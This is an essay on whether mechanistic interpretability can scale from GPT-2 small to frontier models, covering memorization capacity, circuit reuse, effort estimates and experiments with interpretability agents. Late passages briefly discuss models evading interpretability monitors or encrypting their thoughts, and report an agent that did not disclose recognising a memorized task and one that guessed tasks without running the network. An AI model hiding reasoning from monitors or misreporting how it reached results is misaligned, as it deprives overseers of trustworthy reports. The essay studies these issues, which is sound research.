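A complete explanation has to include the information a model stores, so its length may depend on how much the model stores. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured this amount by training models on artificial collections of facts, where each fact was a short record like "USA, capital, Washington D.C.". The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter.

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used synthetic sequences and found that as the amount of data grew, the total a model memorized rose, then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. More precise weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the digits in a weight seem to hold no memorized information. A review of this work in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate by Lu and others (2024) that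 memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data. Mistral Large 4 has about that many parameters.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-2 small could hold 31 to 56 megabytes and Mistral Large 4 could hold 260 to 470 gigabytes, though either model may store less than its capacity. Both studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which supports an exponent of about 1 for the length of an explanation that lists everything.

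The length of a description doesn't measure the effort needed to produce it, though. Nanda and colleagues studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports athletes play. Those facts amount to only about 2,400 bits, which would fit in a short paragraph, yet the team never found out how the neurons look them up. A program could print a much longer list of facts in seconds.

### Distinct behaviours

Most studies of GPT-2 small explain one behaviour at a time, so one way to measure a model's size is to count its behaviours. Extrapolating this way means assuming that each behaviour needs a separate study, and that a larger model takes more work because it can do more things. But there is no agreed way to count behaviours, and the assumption of separate studies fails when behaviours share parts. For example, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits share two heads.

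If circuits from small models recur in larger ones, each new model should need fewer new studies. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the circuit for choosing the indirect object, the heads could change, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The circuits in larger models needed more components.

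This is encouraging, because finding the algorithm is often the hardest part. But the test covers only behaviours that small models already have. It can't show whether a frontier model's additional abilities have counterparts in GPT-2 small, and those abilities are the main reason to study the larger model.

How much recurs also depends on the unit being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different inputs to the same task. On its measure of reuse, whole attention heads and MLP layers typically scored 88.6%, while single neurons scored 3.9%. Part of the high score comes from counting an entire MLP layer as one component, since two inputs can easily use the same layer without using the same neurons in it. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP layers are about 4% of the possible components but up to 41% of a circuit. A researcher may therefore be able to reuse almost all of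 an explanation in terms of heads and layers for the next input, but would have to redo nearly all of an account of each neuron.

### Components needed for one prediction

The most optimistic evidence about large models comes from Oskin, who found small sets of components that are enough for a single prediction when the other components at that position are turned off. A component here is one neuron or one channel of an attention head, so each head in GPT-2 small contributes 64 components.

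The typical set has six components in GPT-2 small and two in each of two models with 7 billion parameters. Across all 18 models in the study, its size ranges from 2 to 21, but the model with 21 is one that Oskin trained with an unusual kind of neuron. Across the twelve released models, the range is 2 to 16.

Read quickly, this suggests that large models are no harder to explain than small ones. Oskin's other counts for the same models point the other way:

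| Components for a typical prediction | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Implied exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough to produce the token alone | 6 | 2 | 2 | −0.3 |
| Enough to reach 90% of the token's net score | 81 | 191 | 330 | 0.2 to 0.35 |
| All of these, plus what they draw on, traced back through the model | 984 | 8,602 | 11,114 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Each exponent comes from a simple comparison of GPT-2 small with one larger model, with size measured by total parameters. The exponents range from below zero to 0.6 for the same kind of event in the same models.

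For the sizes in the first row, the rest of the text still passes through the whole model. The sizes are also upper bounds, because the search may miss a smaller set. The search fails more often in the larger models. It succeeded on 131 of 150 predictions for GPT-2 small but only 32 of 60 for Qwen2.5 7B, and the predictions it failed on may need more components.

Even an accurate count per prediction would reveal little about the whole model. Between 79% and 100% of the distinct components in a model's sets appeared in only one set, so explaining one prediction helps little in explaining the next. In the extreme case of a lookup table, each answer uses a single entry however large the table is, but a complete account of the table still has to include every entry.

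### Fixed costs and the missing slope

The formula at the start of this section multiplies all the work on GPT-2 small by the increase in size. But some of that work doesn't need repeating. Researchers had to invent path patching, write software for editing activations and come up with the idea of superposition, and all of this is now available for any model. A better formula separates these fixed costs from the cost of each item:

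effort = fixed cost + cost per item × number of items

Suppose 15 of the 20 person-years went into tools and concepts and 5 into explaining particular parts of GPT-2 small. If the number of parts grows in proportion to total parameters, Mistral Large 4 would take about 42,000 person-years (15 + 5 × 8,400) instead of 170,000. If only a tenth of a person-year had gone into explaining particular parts, the total would be under 900.

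The work per item can also change. Practice and automation should reduce it, but it would increase if the parts of larger models were harder to describe, as the growth of circuits in the Pythia models suggests. Larger models may also need new concepts, which would add to the fixed work. No one has separated the fixed work on GPT-2 small from the work per item, and many papers contributed to both.

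None of this can be settled with one model, because a line through a single point can have any slope. Finding a takes complete explanations of at least two models, by the same standard, with a record of the effort for each:

a = log(effort for the larger / effort for the smaller) / log(size of the larger / size of the smaller)

If one model were ten times the size of the other and took 30 times the effort, a would be about 1.5. An extrapolation from two models would still be fragile, because an error of a factor of two in one effort figure would change a by 0.3, which over an 8,400-fold increase in size would change the predicted effort by a factor of 15. Adding a third and fourth model of widely different sizes would help much more than a better estimate for GPT-2 small.

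There isn't yet a single data point to extrapolate from, because the reverse engineering of GPT-2 small is unfinished. The tiny networks can't supply one, since they do different tasks and researchers have used different standards for them.

### Matching the measure to the standard

Much of the disagreement about these measures goes away once it is clear what kind of explanation someone wants.

| Standard | Most suitable measure | Reason |
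| --- | --- | --- |
| An account of one prediction | Components per prediction, traced back through the model | The rest of the model can remain unexplained |
| Accounts of selected behaviours | Distinct behaviours | Each needs a study, unless it shares a mechanism with another |
| A label for every component | Neurons and heads | One label each |
| A list of every feature | Features, including rare ones | A missing feature could be the dangerous one |
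| A replacement that predicts as well | Stored information, or total parameters as a substitute | The replacement has to know what the model knows |
| An account that survives every swap it permits | Interactions | One missing connection can make the test fail |
| ARC's surprise accounting | Training compute, as a rough guide | The standard compares the explanation with the optimization in the network |

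The number of active parameters doesn't suit any of these standards well. It is a reasonable guide to how much work it takes to check a model's computation one token at a time, but any standard that covers the whole model has to include the experts that a given token doesn't use.

Interactions are the most relevant measure, because the definition of a complete explanation adopted earlier requires an account that covers ordinary text and holds under every swap. They are also among the hardest to count. Suppose the number of components grows as parameters to the power 0.65, as in Oskin's models, and the number of interactions grows at least in proportion to the number of components and at most as its square. The exponent a then lies between 0.65 and 1.3. Starting from the same 20 person-years, Mistral Large 4 would take between 7,000 and 2.5 million person-years. That range is narrower than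 the one in the first table, but it depends on single neurons and channels being the right components, and on extending a trend from dense models to a model 150 times larger with a different design.

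## The argument from GPT-2 small to frontier models

Some researchers conclude from results like those on GPT-2 small that nobody will fully explain a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) soon enough for it to matter. Their argument has four premises:

1. Researchers have made a serious effort to explain GPT-2 small.
2. Most of the model is still unexplained.
3. A larger model takes at least proportionally more work, so a model a thousand times larger takes at least a thousand times the effort.
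4. That much labour won't be available in time.

Hardly anyone disputes that most of GPT-2 small is unexplained. The premise that effort grows in proportion to model size is open to doubt, but the argument can still hold with a weaker premise. If effort grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.65, Mistral Large 4 would take about 7,000 person-years, or 14 years for an assumed team of 500 people. If effort grows in strict proportion to size, the same team would need 340 years. An optimist therefore has to show that effort grows much more slowly than size, or that the labour can come from somewhere else.

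### Who makes the argument

Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, comes close in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the transcript of a public debate with Lucius Bushnaq in September 2023. Segerie calls the indirect-object study excellent, but points out that its description of the circuit is already huge and still incomplete, although it covers only the choice between two names. He thinks this bears on whether reverse engineering is feasible in general. He also doubts that people can define fuzzy concepts accurately, since linguists' descriptions of language always have gaps. On this view, complete reverse engineering might not be possible even with more labour.

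Greenblatt is more cautious. In his opening statement to the 2023 dialogue with colleagues, he says that current work fails to explain much of models' performance, which makes him think that ambitious success is far away. But he finds it hard to be confident that a new field won't work, and he calls mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some resources. He argues from how much is unexplained and from his 99% threshold, and doesn't extrapolate from the size of GPT-2 small.

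Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objects to the approach itself. In a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", he argues that AI models are complex systems and that people can't expect to reduce them to a manageable set of mechanisms. He recommends studying their representations from the top down. If he is right, it doesn't matter how many person-years reverse engineering would take.

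### The wrong units

The premise about serious effort is weak, because perhaps only two person-years went into projects that covered a whole layer of GPT-2 small or more. Bushnaq adds that much of the work used the wrong units. He thinks labelling neurons and heads is like taking a record of every transistor in a laptop's processor and asking whether a particular one belongs to the web browser. That approach fails because programs aren't divided up by transistor. It would be better to work out how transistor states correspond to program code, which would make the separate programs much easier to follow.

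Bushnaq agrees with Segerie about interpretability's record but draws a different conclusion. He said he could think of only one network, the modular addition transformer, that people had probably reverse engineered correctly. But he blamed the methods, and saw no reason why good interpretability should be "particularly difficult or take particularly long".

Three years later, we can partly check this forecast. Bushnaq and his colleagues at Goodfire have since developed parameter decomposition, which recovered 8% to 27% of the training compute of a model about half the size of GPT-2 small, depending on the test. This is progress with a new kind of unit, but it is slower than his 2023 remarks suggested. The result doesn't show whether the remaining difficulty comes from the method or from the model.

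### Whether size makes a model harder to explain

Bushnaq also has a theoretical reason to expect short explanations, even for large models. A network can have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new inputs. If it had only memorized its examples, it would fail on new ones, so it must have learned something simpler than its list of weights. He thinks this is an algorithm that people could find and write down.

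He supports this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the parameters give the same function. Statisticians often compare models by adding a penalty for complexity to the error:

penalty = ½ × number of parameters × log(number of data points)

In Bushnaq's simplified account, the theory replaces the number of parameters with an effective number, which leaves out every direction in which the parameters can change without affecting the fit. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and fitting the data requires multiplying by 6 in total. Every pair with ab = 6 works equally well, so the two parameters count as one. Bushnaq says that trained networks have far fewer effective parameters than total parameters.

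The first part of this argument doesn't apply directly to GPT-2 small. Its 40 gigabytes of training text come to very roughly 10 billion tokens, about 80 times its number of parameters, so its success on new text doesn't prove that it has a description shorter than its weights. The argument about effective parameters could still apply, but Bushnaq didn't estimate the effective number for any language model.

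Segerie raised a different problem. Strong chess players memorize how to play certain endgames, and a chess program's skill in them may also have no short description. Bushnaq replied that the parts of the program responsible for such skills work like a database, which researchers can set aside while they study how the rest of the program uses it. Nanda and colleagues recommended treating facts about athletes the same way.

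Segerie called Bushnaq's reasoning probably one of the best arguments he had heard for interpretability, but said it didn't show that people could understand the short description. A commenter on the transcript said training might reduce a trillion parameters to an effective 100 million "or whatever", which would still be far too much for a person to comprehend. The figure is only an illustration, but it is close to the size of GPT-2 small. Even if large models were that compressible, researchers would still face a task about as large as reverse engineering GPT-2 small, which they haven't finished.

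Another objection to proportional growth is that small models may be unusually messy. A small model may lack the capacity to learn a clean concept, so it might rely on several rough substitutes that a larger model doesn't need. Some results fit this idea, such as Oskin's smaller sets of components in models with 7 billion parameters and the greater accuracy of probes in larger models.

Other results suggest that small models are simpler. The indirect-object circuit gains components in larger Pythia models, and GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. Even if a larger model represents some concepts more cleanly, it can take more work to explain in total because it has more concepts. Nanda said in the 2023 dialogue that he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. If so, a larger model probably has more of these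 heuristics. Nobody seems to have settled the question by applying one strict test to the same kind of explanation across a family of models.

### Progress by jumps

Extrapolating from person-years assumes that methods improve gradually. One new idea could make most of the old effort irrelevant, as would happen if Bushnaq is right about units. Nanda similarly suggested in 2023 that models might look messy mainly because of superposition, and that very good sparse autoencoders could make them much clearer. The sceptics in the dialogue called this coherent but said it needed its own justification. Someone who considers the existing results a mess can't also use them as evidence that the approach is working.

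Researchers have since tested this possibility on GPT-2 small, at least with the autoencoders built so far. By 2024 they had dictionaries for every layer of the model, which contained thousands of readable entries but did not explain it completely. This doesn't count much against Nanda, who had also said he would be surprised if autoencoders reached the precision the sceptics wanted. But it shows that a major new method can leave the main problem unsolved.

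In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao describes how researchers might progress from smaller models to larger ones. They would first design good measures of interpretability and improve their methods against them until they had an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which is about as large as GPT-2 small. Studying it would then teach them how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Gao hopes that small models contain recurring patterns that later methods could exploit, so that researchers wouldn't have to start from scratch each time.

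He concedes that his team's weight-sparse training cannot itself reach frontier models. Its value is that it requires few assumptions about what researchers will find. But it produces new models that people can understand, so an interpretable GPT-1 wouldn't by itself explain GPT-2 small or any frontier model already in use.

The possibility of jumps makes any forecast less certain, including an optimistic one. It's a good reason not to treat 170,000 person-years as a prediction. But nobody can tell from the record when the next jump will come or whether it will be large enough.

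### Agents that explain circuits

AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and run code, could also do the inspection that people don't have time for. Interpretability methods produce far more output than anyone can read, and *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) points out that much of the inspection is repetitive. Agents could help even if they were no better at it than people.

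Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent on six circuits that people had already analysed. Three of them are in GPT-2 small: the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit and a circuit for completing acronyms. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the heads and MLPs in each circuit. For each component, it repeated three steps:

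1. It read the results of its previous experiments.
2. It wrote down three to five possible roles for the component.
3. It designed new experiments, often with new prompts, to decide between them.

Claude made about 14 tool calls per component to settle on a description, then sorted the components into groups with similar roles. GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

The agent was competitive with the human analyses but didn't match them consistently. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one go, did about as well. In one case, the agent seems to have improved on earlier research, which had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous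 token in only 42% of cases.

The agreement with published results on GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because Claude had memorized some of them. When the researchers asked it about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run anything, it correctly listed the three name-mover heads and all four S-inhibition heads. It also named two duplicate-token heads, 1.4 and 2.2, that Wang and colleagues don't include in that class. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task.

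To find out whether the agent used its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

An agent that worked only from memory would do equally well at any α. This agent's accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so it must have relied partly on the results. At lower values its accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because it recognized the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

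The team also developed a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, the researchers measured

distance = ½ × (change after swapping where the heads attend + change after swapping what they copy)

They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. On the indirect-object circuit, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On the acronym circuit, the agent's groups averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30 and the published groups scored 0.16. The agent can therefore find real structure, though not reliably. The score measures only whether the right heads are grouped together, so a good group could still have a false description.

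### Explanations without an answer to remember

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. To avoid testing what an agent might recall, they chose these models and left out two indirect-object tasks. Their agent had to give each component one of five general roles, describe what that component did and work out the overall task.

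| Model behind the agent | Correct general role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The scores for general roles are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role. An agent that always named that role would score 44%. The circuits are also small and average about two components each.

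The agents were good at proposing explanations and worse at testing them. In a sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the three strongest models followed from their observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% of Claude's. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It tested its explanation by changing something inside the network in only 15 of the 31 tasks. In four, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

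They then tried their agent on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers. Claude described eight of the ten components correctly, GPT-5.4 six, and Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the small networks, only one. Gemini often described a signal that accompanied the answer as a cause of it. This is a small test, with one circuit and ten components, but it suggests that success on artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

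Other agents could check the work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built one that reads an interpretability project, reruns its code and tests whether the findings hold in new cases. They tried it on 30 projects, including ten in which an agent repeated published work, ten in which an agent explored an open question and ten by people. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. Many of these failures were ordinary coding problems, some of which the research agents fixed as they went, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the conclusions were wrong.

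Some of the problems affected the results. When an agent repeated the work on acronyms, it reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The checking agent reran the analysis and got 0.72, then found that the first run had used only some of the examples. Overall, the checking agent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had noticed, and another 51 that they had missed. An AI reviewer without access to the code agreed with the human reviewers much less often. The human reviewers were three of the researchers, so an independent group needs to repeat the comparison.

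### How much labour agents could save

These experiments make the premise about labour much less secure than it was in 2023. One pass over every head and neuron in GPT-2 small, at 14 tool calls each, would take about 520,000 calls, which would be exhausting for people but is feasible for software. The models tested are no longer the newest, and better ones will probably make fewer coding mistakes.

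But Haklay and Khan gave their agents an already known circuit for a single task. Nobody seems to have published a test in which agents explain a previously unexplained part of GPT-2 small on ordinary text and their explanation then replaces that part with little loss. Agents could soon supply the missing work if it is only patient inspection, but they may help less if researchers first need a new idea about which units to inspect, because 520,000 calls about the wrong units would produce poor labels.

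Handing the harder part to AI systems also creates a safety problem. Segerie would rather use AI systems to write an understandable program that does what a language model does than reverse engineer the model. Bushnaq objected that a system able to invent such a program would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have to trust it before they had the tools to check it. Segerie replied that the same is true of a system clever enough to reverse engineer GPT-4. Both concerns are weaker for agents that only run tests a person can check.

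### What GPT-2 small might leave out

A complete explanation of GPT-2 small might prove little about frontier models, although the debate so far has assumed it would be good news for them. The sceptics in the 2023 dialogue argued that interpretability has to deal with properties of powerful future models that current ones don't have. Someone who fully explained GPT-2 small would learn how a model predicts grammar, common phrases and some facts, but might learn nothing about long-term planning or deception if GPT-2 small does neither.

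*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives examples of more complex computation in Anthropic's models. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. Another example is a circuit for planning ahead for rhymes in a poem. Nobody knows how much of this computation has a simpler counterpart in GPT-2 small.

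One proposal in the dialogue would test whether researchers can explain what a larger model adds. They would take a task that the larger model does far better, work out how it does the task, and add that explanation to the smaller model as a component. If the smaller model then made up 80% of the difference, the explanation would have to contain much of what the smaller model had lacked. For this purpose, the test is better than measuring average loss on all text.

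Bushnaq would start with talking, an ability that small models do have. Nobody understands how language models are able to talk at all, and he compares us to a 17th-century scholar looking at a modern car. The scholar needs to understand the engine before listing every plate and cable. His test of success is whether a person can, without training a network, write a program that uses language about as well as the model does. People tried for decades to write such programs and never matched even GPT-3, so models must contain methods that nobody has written down.

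GPT-2 small may not be the easiest place to look for those methods. TinyStories models, trained on simple children's stories, can produce mostly grammatical English with only one or two layers. Writing a readable program that does the same would be a smaller goal than completely explaining GPT-2 small, and more informative than finding another circuit for a single task.

The risk is that a model consists of a vast number of small rules and tables, with no short algorithm underneath. An outline that leaves most of them out might then fail to produce coherent text. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post raised a related possibility, that researchers could explain a model on each of many small regions of its data without any one explanation holding for all of them. Finding that a small model works this way would still be useful, because it would count against Bushnaq's hope for a short algorithm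 and give researchers a reason to expect the same of larger models.

Failure to explain GPT-2 small would therefore be stronger evidence about frontier models than success. If a large, well-organized effort failed, that would be a bad sign for frontier models, unless small models are unusually messy. Success would remove one reason for pessimism but leave the abilities that matter most for safety unexamined.

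### What follows for research

The participants agree on more of the evidence than their conclusions suggest. The table shows where each of them agrees or disagrees with the pessimistic argument.

| Who | Response to the argument | What they would pursue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Segerie | Largely accepts it | Systems made of limited parts that people can monitor |
| Hendrycks | Accepts the conclusion, because models are complex systems | Study of representations from the top down |
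| Greenblatt | Leans towards the conclusion, with much uncertainty | Methods that prove useful on measurable tasks |
| Nanda | Largely accepts the conclusion, but denies that safety requires a complete explanation | Partial understanding aimed at specific safety problems |
| Bushnaq | Denies that the work has to grow with size | The right units, and the algorithms built from them |
| Gao | Denies that past progress sets the pace | Interpretable small models, then larger ones |
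| ARC | Denies that people have to understand the explanation | Algorithms that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights |
| Amodei | Hopes for rapid progress, and doesn't require a complete explanation | A "brain scan" that finds most problems |

Nanda's views changed less than it may appear. In 2023 he already thought that explaining an important part of a model, or the gist of it, might be enough. By late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind had adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a safety problem and judge a method by whether it helps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this as one of six orientations in the field, along with the ambitious and automated ones. They also say it's unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough for the failures that both matter most and are poorly handled by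 behavioural tests.

Interpretability work can be ambitious without requiring anyone to understand the whole model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes a system that would let a doctor ask why a model suggested a diagnosis, spot a false assumption and have an agent correct the model permanently. The proposal has no results yet.

Gao defends complete understanding on the grounds that partial methods may stop working without warning. He compares them to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information per experiment and can give a misleading overall picture, while a debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also expects very advanced AI to differ from current models, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

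A commenter on his post gives another reason. If developers use an interpretability tool to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favour models that don't trigger the tool, including any that only hide the problem. The commenter expects this to limit how useful partial methods can become. Deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem, and might be harder to evade. Another commenter fears that an AI could encrypt its thoughts. Researchers with a complete account would at least notice computation they couldn't explain, whereas those with a partial account already expect gaps.

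This is the main disagreement between Gao and Nanda, and studying GPT-2 small can't settle it because it depends on how future models respond to being monitored. In practice, their views may be closer than their slogans suggest. Nanda called complete understanding unattainable, but he also wants ambitious work to continue because its results are more likely to apply to very different future systems. Gao admits that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

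ARC's approach does not require explanations that humans can understand, but finding explanations is still difficult. One of ARC's networks, with 432 parameters, remains unsolved.

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is the most hopeful of the group about frontier models. He wants a check-up that would probably find tendencies to deceive, weaknesses that users could exploit and many other problems. He cites as evidence of progress an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with interpretability tools. He also cites the discovery of more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though that count probably includes many dead dictionary entries. He thinks even a small model may have a billion or more features.

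His argument depends heavily on the premise about time. He wrote in 2025 that he would "bet strongly" on such a check-up within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If so, the check-up would come at least three years too late. He suggests that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability, but that wouldn't close the gap. His hope depends on slower progress in AI, faster progress in interpretability or, as Anthropic's separate goal for 2027 implies, tools that can reliably detect most problems long before anyone can explain a whole model.
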